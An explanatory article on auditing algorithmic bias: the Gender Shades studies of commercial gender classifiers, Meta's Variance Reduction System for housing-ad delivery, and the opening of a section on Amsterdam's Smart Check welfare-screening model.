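A gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". In 2017 several large companies sold this feature as part of face-analysis services that other developers could build into their products. That year two researchers found that three of these services misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. The vendors retrained their models and the errors fell, but nobody had settled what "gender" meant in the label, which makes the right answer harder to check than it seems.

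### A face set built from parliaments

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, started by running commercial programs on photographs of herself. Some did not find a face, and those that did consistently got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Standard tests were unlikely to reveal these errors. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled two widely used sets of test faces by skin type and found that 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set, which came from the US government.

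They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, the countries' populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour, and the photographs were public. The set was 21% darker-skinned women, 25% darker-skinned men, 23% lighter-skinned women and 30% lighter-skinned men.

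Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. Skin type also affects how well a photograph is exposed, since default camera settings often favour lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from light to dark and which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including the two researchers, labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which made the results less sensitive to labels that were off by one type. Such errors are likely when labelling from a photograph alone. The labellers judged gender from each person's name, title and appearance.

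### The four combined groups

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
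| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The set had about 271 darker-skinned women, so even Microsoft's 20.8% error rate has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 26%, while no product misclassified more than about three of the 385 lighter-skinned men. MIT News reports that two of the products misclassified nearly 47% of women with the darkest of the six skin types, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

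The paper appears to swap the names of two measures, the PPV and the true positive rate. It reports that Microsoft made no errors on men in the South African portraits, yet lists a true positive rate of 84.2% for darker-skinned men. Both can be true only if the 84.2% is really the PPV. The paper defines its error rate as one minus the PPV, which would be a share of predictions, but if the names are swapped, the error rate is a share of people.

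Nearly all of Face++'s errors on darker-skinned people were on women, and it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Separate figures for skin type and for gender would have missed this. The error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, suggest a general weakness on darker skin.

The cause of the gap is less certain. The African portraits generally had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types. The products misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Skin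 colour itself may not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. Later work by Muthukumar and colleagues pointed to the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks.

### The second audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and published them with the names in February 2018. On 21 August 2018 they tested the products again on the same portraits. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions and that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. They also added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, to the audit.

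| Error on darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos misclassified none of the lighter-skinned men, so their gaps in 2018 were about as wide as those of the named companies a year earlier. Public naming probably helped the named companies improve, since Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they released their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the comparison can't establish that naming made the difference. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper.

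Amazon called the test "ill-advised" and said the researchers had not used the software as intended, according to ITPro's *MIT research finds ethnic and gender bias in Amazon Rekognition*. ITIF (2019), a US technology think tank, accepted that some systems were less accurate on darker and female faces but argued that the audit exaggerated the problem by ignoring confidence scores. Many products return such a score with each label, and a careful customer could discard labels with low scores.

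The objection has some merit. In its own test on a replica of the face set, IBM counted only predictions with confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the second audit. But discarding uncertain predictions also affects groups unequally. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would leave more of these women with no answer, much as a high match threshold in the police test missed more Black men. A customer needs both the error rate among the answers and the share of each group that gets an answer to judge such a product fairly.

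### How retraining on balanced data works

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its total error on a set of labelled examples. If darker-skinned women are 4% of the examples, mistakes on them add little to that total, and the model can keep it low by learning cues that work for everyone else. Adding more of their faces makes those mistakes a larger share of the total, so training does more to reduce them. It also shows the model more of the variety within the group, while giving more weight to the same few photographs would not.

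Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. It reported that errors fell by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for all women. Puri said IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. Both companies therefore changed the data and the model together, and neither published enough detail to show how much of the improvement came from the data.

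In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the data by training the same small network on two public face sets, UTKFace and FairFace, and on a more balanced set they assembled from those two and other collections.

| Share classified correctly | UTKFace | FairFace | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
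| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The gap between white and Black women shrinks from 28 points to about six, but part of the new equality comes from lower accuracy for other people. Between the first set and the last, accuracy rises 17 points for Black women and falls 19 points for Black men. Bahiru and colleagues describe the lower overall accuracy as a deliberate trade-off. The commercial products did not need this trade-off. Their overall errors fell as the gaps closed, perhaps because the vendors added data and improved their models at the same time.

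Some of the difference between the columns may also come from easier or harder test faces. Each face set was split into training and test portions, and the results suggest that each model was tested only on its own set's test portion. For example, there are figures for infants for the balanced model but not for the UTKFace and FairFace models. Bahiru and colleagues also cite work by Krishnan and colleagues in which gender classifiers trained on balanced data still performed unequally.

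Collecting more faces raises a problem of consent, especially for the groups a vendor has neglected, because those are the people whose photographs it now most wants. After the first audit, IBM assembled a large dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on the website Flickr under open licences. Those people had no way to agree to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

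### Why a better score may not carry over

The second audit used the same 1,270 people as the first. The researchers had not released the set between the audits, but the paper explained how to rebuild it, and IBM did so. A company that knows the test set can tune its model to those faces, deliberately or not, without improving as much on others. Only a new set of faces would show whether that had happened.

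The portraits were also easy to classify, since the members of parliament in them face the camera in good light, with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru chose such pictures deliberately and expected higher error rates on ordinary ones. The set covered three African and three Nordic countries, so it provided little evidence about people from East or South Asia.

The second audit's error rates excluded any photograph in which the software found no face. That is reasonable for measuring the gender label, but it omits the failure that Buolamwini had first run into. It also means that a product would get a better score if it failed to detect the faces that are hardest to classify.

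Progress on gender labels also does not imply progress on other tasks that use the same kind of software. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rate.

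### Auditing through queries alone

Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the vendors' models or training data. They used the products as any outside developer would, submitting photographs whose labels they already knew and comparing the errors by group. Anyone with a suitable test set can do this, although an auditor may breach the vendor's terms of service or risk liability under US computer-fraud law.

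The number of queries an audit needs depends on the size of the gap. A few hundred people per group are plenty for detecting a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points, but much less useful for confirming a repair. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate in 2018 represents about four misclassified women, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit that stops as soon as it has enough evidence. The auditor first sets a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points. After each answer from the classifier, a program finds the best explanation of the data with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it, then compares how well they fit. The auditor declares a violation if the first fits about 16 times better, and compliance if the second fits about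 five times better. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

They tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing selection rates for men and women. With access only to the model's decisions, the audit needed an average of 191 queries for a 17-point gap and 2,349 for a nine-point gap, where a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. Access to the model's raw internal scores cut these averages to 77 and 708. The scores are an imperfect substitute for decisions, however, because a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in decisions.

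The results were worse for a measure closer to the one in *Gender Shades*, the share of people with the property whom the model correctly identifies. When the gap was 7.5 points and the tolerance was five, 80% of audits using only the model's decisions were inconclusive, and adding the model's scores did not reliably help. If a regulator sets a strict limit, many audits of borderline products will probably be inconclusive.

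Auditing more groups, or measuring bias more precisely, takes even more queries. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, note that if an auditor only samples people from each group, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of groups and to the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many queries. The main alternative is to build a copy of the model from its outputs and study that, but this could let an auditor steal the product.

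Ajarra and Basu also consider a vendor that recognises the audit and gives fairer answers while it lasts. In their method, the auditor submits people in pairs, one from each group, and learns only how the two predictions differ. They prove that a version of this method still works if the vendor tampers with each comparison less than half the time. A vendor that tampers more often could deceive the auditor, so outside testing works best when the vendor can't tell the auditor's queries from a customer's.

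### What the label measured

All of these error rates depend on a correct label for each face, but Buolamwini and Gebru found nothing in the companies' documentation to explain whether the products were meant to identify a person's sex or gender identity. They labelled people male or female by appearance, and wrote that these two categories did not capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the vendors had not defined the construct that their labels were meant to measure.

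Whether a label counts as an error depends on what the software is meant to report. If it labels a transgender woman "male", it is wrong about her gender identity but right about the sex recorded at her birth, though many people would object to a product that reported the latter. If it is meant to report how she looks to a stranger, whether the label is right depends on which stranger is judging. The 2018 figures can't be used to separate these cases, because the researchers did not ask the members of parliament how they identified and did not report results for transgender people.

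Neither of the available labels, male or female, is right for non-binary people. A Jezebel investigation found that Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, frequently misgendered transgender people and misgendered every person in a set of photographs of explicitly non-binary people. Balanced training data cannot reduce the error rate for non-binary people, because the design gives the model no correct label to learn. Bahiru and colleagues planned to include "other" as a gender in a fully inclusive dataset, but left it out for lack of data. A third label would still have to be guessed from a face, which does not show how someone identifies.

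Some scholars go further and argue that these systems treat the division into male and female as biological and fixed, and use white faces as the standard for how the sexes differ. Others, including Hamidi and colleagues in qualitative research on transgender and non-binary people, have studied the effects of software that reduces gender to two categories. On this view, a classifier that was equally accurate for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women would still be doing something it should not.

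Perceived gender is the right target for some uses. A blind person, for example, may want to know that a photograph appears to show a woman, which is roughly what a sighted friend would say. For that use, the accuracy gap that the audits measured is a real defect. It is a mistake, however, for a customer to treat the same output as a fact about the person.

### Withdrawal, and what is still on sale

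IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020, during protests over racial justice in the United States, and shut down its service. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its labels for gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup and emotion. It closed them to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

Microsoft had already cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5% on the audit's portraits when it announced that it would drop gender prediction. The announcement cited the risk that predicting sensitive attributes could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services, not a remaining gap in accuracy. A more accurate classifier does not remove that risk and may make misuse more effective. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2022)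 that AI systems need to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve". Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people, where users want a description of appearance.

Amazon kept the label and narrowed its stated meaning. In the documentation for AWS, its cloud-computing arm, Amazon describes Rekognition's output as a binary prediction based on a face's physical appearance in a particular image, and tells customers not to use it to determine gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor whom the software might label female because of his long wig and earrings. *Gender class*, a programming-library page that reproduces Amazon's text, includes advice against using the predictions to make decisions. Amazon now defines the label more clearly than any of the three vendors did in 2017, but the service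 still labels each face, and it is up to customers to follow the advice.

Amazon recommends using Rekognition's gender classification for totals, such as the percentage of women among a platform's users. Using totals protects individuals from some harms, but errors that run mostly in one direction still distort the result. At the error rate of August 2018, Rekognition would have classified about 69 of every 100 darker-skinned women as women. Unless it mislabelled a similar number of men as women, a customer measuring its audience would have underestimated how many were women.

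## Meta's housing ads: adjusting delivery while the system runs

In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began correcting the delivery of US housing ads while each ad was running. The vendors of gender classifiers had instead corrected their models between releases. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who have seen an ad so far with the people who could have seen it, then raises or lowers the chance that the next user sees it. Meta built the system to settle a federal discrimination case. In an outside test it narrowed racial gaps in delivery, but ads reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

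### How predicted response shapes an audience

Each time a user reaches a slot for an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target that user. The ad with the highest total value wins, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

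The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user.

A small difference in the prediction can decide who sees an ad. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $5, a quality score of 0.05, and a predicted click rate of 4% for one user and 2% for another. Its total value is 0.25 for the first user and 0.15 for the second. If the best competing ad scores 0.20 in both auctions, only the first user sees the housing ad. If women get the higher prediction more often than men, most viewers will be women, even though the advertiser targeted everyone in the city. This can happen even when the predictions are correct, so a more accurate model would not necessarily fix it. When it launched VRS, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests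 and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even without demographic targeting.

An ad's audience can be lopsided even when Meta's algorithm is not the cause, for example because other advertisers are bidding more for women, which makes women more expensive to reach. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes how researchers separate the two causes. They run two ads at the same time, targeted at the same people, and choose ads that a biased algorithm would probably treat differently, such as one for a job that mostly men do and one for a job that mostly women do. Competition from other advertisers affects both ads alike, so any difference in who sees them comes from the platform. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and found that Facebook skewed job and housing ads by gender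 and race even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally.

### The 2022 settlement

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups. The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019. Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, which moved the case to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*.

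The Justice Department sued Meta and filed a proposed settlement on 21 June 2022. The case was the US government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The department challenged targeting options that let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, a "lookalike" tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and the delivery algorithm itself.

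Meta agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected characteristics, and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, when Meta launched VRS for housing ads. Later that year, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads.

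### From an ad's viewers to a changed bid

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the system they helped build at Meta. For each housing ad, the system starts with the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. It then uses a sample of about 6,000 users to estimate each group's share of all the ad impressions this audience received in that period. An impression is one showing of an ad, so someone who saw 600 ads counts twice as much as someone who saw 300.

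Next, the system counts the ad's impressions by group. It uses the gender that users report. Meta does not store users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. The odds that someone with that surname and ZIP code is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one. This is a probability of 67%, which is above Meta's 50% cut-off, so the system counts this person as Black.

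Meta then adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's group by comparing totals. Meta adds the noise separately to each batch of impressions, and the errors partly cancel as batches accumulate, so the measurement is least reliable early in a campaign and for ads with few impressions. If the noise is typically about 10 impressions in a batch of 100, the error is 10% after one batch. After 25 batches, it is about 50 impressions in 2,500, or 2%. Meta's published descriptions of VRS don't give the real batch size or noise level.

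The system then calculates the variance, which here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the distribution of impressions to match that of the eligible audience. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the audience and its share of impressions. If women and men are each 50% of the eligible audience, but women receive 62% of the impressions and men 38%, the variance is (12 + 12)/2, or 12 percentage points. Meta calculates a separate variance for race, with the categories Black, Hispanic, white and other.

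The last part is a controller, a small neural network whose output changes the bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user's activity and whether each group is currently above or below its eligible share. The size of the gap is not an input, so gaps of one point and 20 points lead to the same adjustment. One controller handles gender and another handles race, and the ad gets a higher bid only if both signal an increase. Otherwise, the version that did best in Meta's tests lowers the bid.

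Neither controller receives the user's gender or race. During training, each received one score per batch of impressions, based on how many went to under-served groups and how many to over-served ones. Over many batches, each controller learned which kinds of user tend to raise the score, in effect learning to guess from behaviour which users belong to an under-served group. Leaving gender and race out of the inputs protects privacy, but the system's decisions can still depend on them indirectly.

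In the example, the controller for gender would now favour users whose activity resembles men's. Because the variance covers the whole campaign, the early skew takes time to correct. If women received 620 of the first 1,000 impressions and the next 1,000 were evenly split, the variance would still be six points. For the variance to reach zero, women would have to receive only 380 of the second 1,000.

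Meta's engineers tested the system for two weeks on live ads that had at least 300 impressions. The share of ads with a variance above 10% was 76% lower for gender and 54% lower for race than among ads outside the system. In simulations, the reductions were 92% and 68%. The engineers attributed the difference to the demands of running live and to auctions that the simulator did not fully reproduce.

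### The targets and the reviewer's figures

The settlement requires a minimum share of housing ads to have a variance of 10% or less, and sets another minimum share for a variance of 5% or less. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks the results every four months. The table combines Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024, with its report from earlier that year, which covers September to December 2023.

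| Share of ads within the limit | Target | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ads with at least 300 impressions* | | | |
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| *Ads with more than 1,000 impressions* | | | |
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
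| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and most of the figures improved. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both used totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms little more than the arithmetic. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process to look for faults. It did not buy test ads or see what advertisers paid.

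The limits are loose for small groups. If Black users make up 8% of an ad's eligible audience and receive none of its impressions, the variance can be as low as eight points, which is within the 10% limit. Measuring race and gender separately can also hide a gap. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and the ad's impressions go 13% to Black women, 37% to Black men, 37% to white women and 13% to white men. Black users and women each receive half the impressions, so both variances are zero, although Black women receive only about half the impressions that would match their share of the audience.

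### When the estimated race is wrong

BISG tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas, which is a problem in a system meant to widen access to housing. For example, in a ZIP code that is home to three times as large a share of white Americans as of Black Americans, the probability that a resident with the same surname as before is Black falls to 18%. Meta would count all residents with that name as white, including the 18% who are Black.

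Such errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 50% Black and 50% white, its actual audience is 62% Black, and the method misclassifies 20% of each group as the other. The measured Black share of the actual audience is then 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 57.2%. The eligible audience still measures 50%, so a true variance of 12 points appears as 7.2, and an ad that breaks the 10% limit passes. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates.

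If the errors are even like this, they shrink the measured gap without reversing it. The controller still adjusts delivery the right way because it uses only the gap's direction, but the compliance figures are affected more because they depend on its size. The errors may be uneven, however, if the algorithm favours users whose names make their race easy to guess, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small. Rieke and colleagues found errors in both directions when they estimated racial disparities among Uber users, though the estimates could still show which group was worse off.

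Imana and colleagues propose a correction for outside audits. An auditor first measures the method's error rates on people whose race is known, such as voters in states that record it, then uses those rates to adjust the totals that the platform reports. In simulations, this revealed skews that did not show up in the uncorrected figures, especially when the sample or the skew was small. The researchers could not tell whether VRS makes any such adjustment. In tests on invented data, Guidehouse found that the compliance figures were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, but it accepted the cut-off because it is common practice.

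Meta leaves users of unknown gender out of the gender figures, and omits some impressions from the race figures because the location is unknown or has too few residents for a reliable estimate. Guidehouse judged the combined effect of these omissions too small to change whether Meta met its targets.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, argues that an audit in this position should publish a baseline beside each figure. Tomar simulated audits that chose among five ways of training a model on US census survey data. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and different random settings changed it in 54%. Without that baseline, a reader would blame the missing labels for what was mostly ordinary instability. Tomar also wants audits to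 list the methods they compared and report results for combinations of race and sex.

Tomar hid the labels from the models but used them to measure the results. Meta and its reviewer have no complete record of race, so their uncertainty is greater than any in the simulation. A fuller report on VRS would therefore show how the compliance figures change under different BISG cut-offs, how often BISG is wrong for each group, and what share of impressions Meta left out.

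### An outside test with matched ads

Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test of VRS. Meta applies the system to any ad whose advertiser declares it to be about housing, so they ran each ad twice, once with that declaration and once without. Real housing ads must carry the declaration, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected Meta to show the hair product ad mostly to Black women and the golf ad mostly to white men.

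The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter list, which records race and gender, and included equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race. To infer race from location, the researchers chose only Black voters from some media markets and only white voters from the others. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

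Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The effect on gender was smaller because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS. If real housing ads behave similarly, VRS may contribute little to Meta's high scores for gender.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average result of the ads that ran with VRS. This favours the system, because those ads will tend to lie close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people from each group on their lists Meta had matched to accounts. Black users were 43% of the matched accounts and 42% of the average audience under VRS, so the estimate is probably about right.

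Declaring the ad to be about employment or credit changed delivery much less than declaring it to be about housing. In the hair-product test, Black users received 60–65% of impressions without VRS, 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it an employment or credit ad. The settlement sets no targets for employment or credit ads, and the version of VRS that Meta voluntarily applies to them appears considerably weaker.

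Across all pairs, VRS also reduced the number of different people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because when a fixed budget reaches fewer people, each person costs more to reach. The figures come from small, one-day campaigns that were not for housing, and the two ads in each pair had to use separate audiences so that they would not compete. Meta's engineers found that their own results took about two weeks to settle, so the effects on reach and cost could be different in a long campaign.

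### Meeting the target by showing ads to fewer people

A system can equalise two groups by helping the one behind or by taking from the one ahead. Legal and ethical writers call the second approach levelling down. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad under VRS, including the group the system was supposed to help. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain in the other.

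The published design suggests that this happens because Meta's system is better at withholding an ad than at winning new viewers for it. When the system lowers a bid, the ad drops to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time, but when it raises one, the ad reaches the top only about 40% of the time. Meta may have changed these settings since 2023, and nobody outside the company has tested this explanation.

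Levelling down also appears in other fairness corrections. In Tomar's simulations, setting separate thresholds to equalise error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Few of those models were accurate enough for an auditor to recommend, but many would have counted as improvements in a report that gave only the gap between groups.

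Ebadolahi (2025) makes this objection in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for Upturn, a US group that works on technology and civil rights. Ebadolahi argues that Meta can meet its targets by showing ads to fewer people, because the targets don't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Two of the researchers who tested VRS gave feedback on the document, and it relies on their results, so it is not separate evidence. Ebadolahi also proposes minimum standards, including a ban on levelling down and protection against discrimination on any legally protected ground, since VRS covers only race and gender.

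The terms are permissive in other ways too. They count impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also give tiny and huge ads equal weight. Imana and colleagues illustrated the effect of this weighting with nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes spending data for those. The target for race lets 19% of large ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the biggest 19% in the sample, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers do not say that Meta does this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

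Austin (2023), Meta's civil rights chief, set out Meta's position in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system makes delivery more equitable, protects privacy, and has met the standards agreed with the government. Austin conceded that methods were still evolving but wrote that "we cannot wait for consensus to make progress". This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect system, but it predates the outside test and does not address the loss of reach.

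Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the large majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at a lower cost per person. VRS therefore costs more because of how Meta built it, and the settlement's goals do not require the extra cost.

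Splitting a budget equally between groups does not guarantee equal impressions. Advertisers also rarely know their audience's race, and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes. But Meta would then have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them an ad, which its engineers designed VRS to avoid. A smaller change would keep VRS but require that it not reduce an ad's total impressions.

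### Whether a matched audience means fair access

The settlement is meant to secure fair access to housing, which Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures by how closely an ad's impressions match its eligible audience. Timmaraju and colleagues chose that baseline because Meta's policies already limit discriminatory targeting and because the ranking algorithm does not determine who fits the advertiser's criteria. If those criteria identify the people who qualify for the home, the measure resembles equal opportunity, in which qualified people have the same chance of seeing the ad whatever their group. If the criteria are only a rough guess at who might be interested, it resembles equal selection rates. The engineers accept either reading, and because people disagree about what fairness means, calculation can't settle which one is right.

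The baseline has weaknesses under both readings. It includes the advertiser's choice of region, so an ad aimed at a mostly white area can have a mostly white audience and a variance of zero. It also gives more weight to people who see more ads, and how many ads a person sees depends partly on Meta's past delivery. Ebadolahi therefore argues that the goal should not depend on past delivery.

After an ad is shown, a person still has to notice it, enquire, apply and be accepted, and a landlord or lender can discriminate at any later stage. Matching audiences removes one early barrier, which helps if people would otherwise never learn of a vacancy. Measuring how much it helps would require comparing enquiries, applications and tenancies across groups with and without the correction, and the compliance reports don't contain that data.

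### After the court's oversight

The Justice Department announced when it agreed on the targets that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no extension, so oversight has probably ended.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded on 9 July 2026 that US advertisers still had to declare when an ad was for housing. That declaration switched VRS on in the outside test, but it also triggers Meta's limits on targeting, so Meta could still require it without running VRS. Anyone with an advertising account could check by repeating the test, which cost $40 for each pair of ads.

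## Amsterdam's welfare screening: reweighting the training data

The city of Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, before launching it. The city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. In tests, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, the reverse of the original pattern, and the city abandoned it.

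### What the model predicted

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), the report of an investigation by three newsrooms.

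The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

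Amsterdam officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly based on an algorithm's risk profiles, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague had also ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, an investigator then checked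 whether the flag was justified, a colleague carried out any full investigation, and a third employee decided on the benefit.

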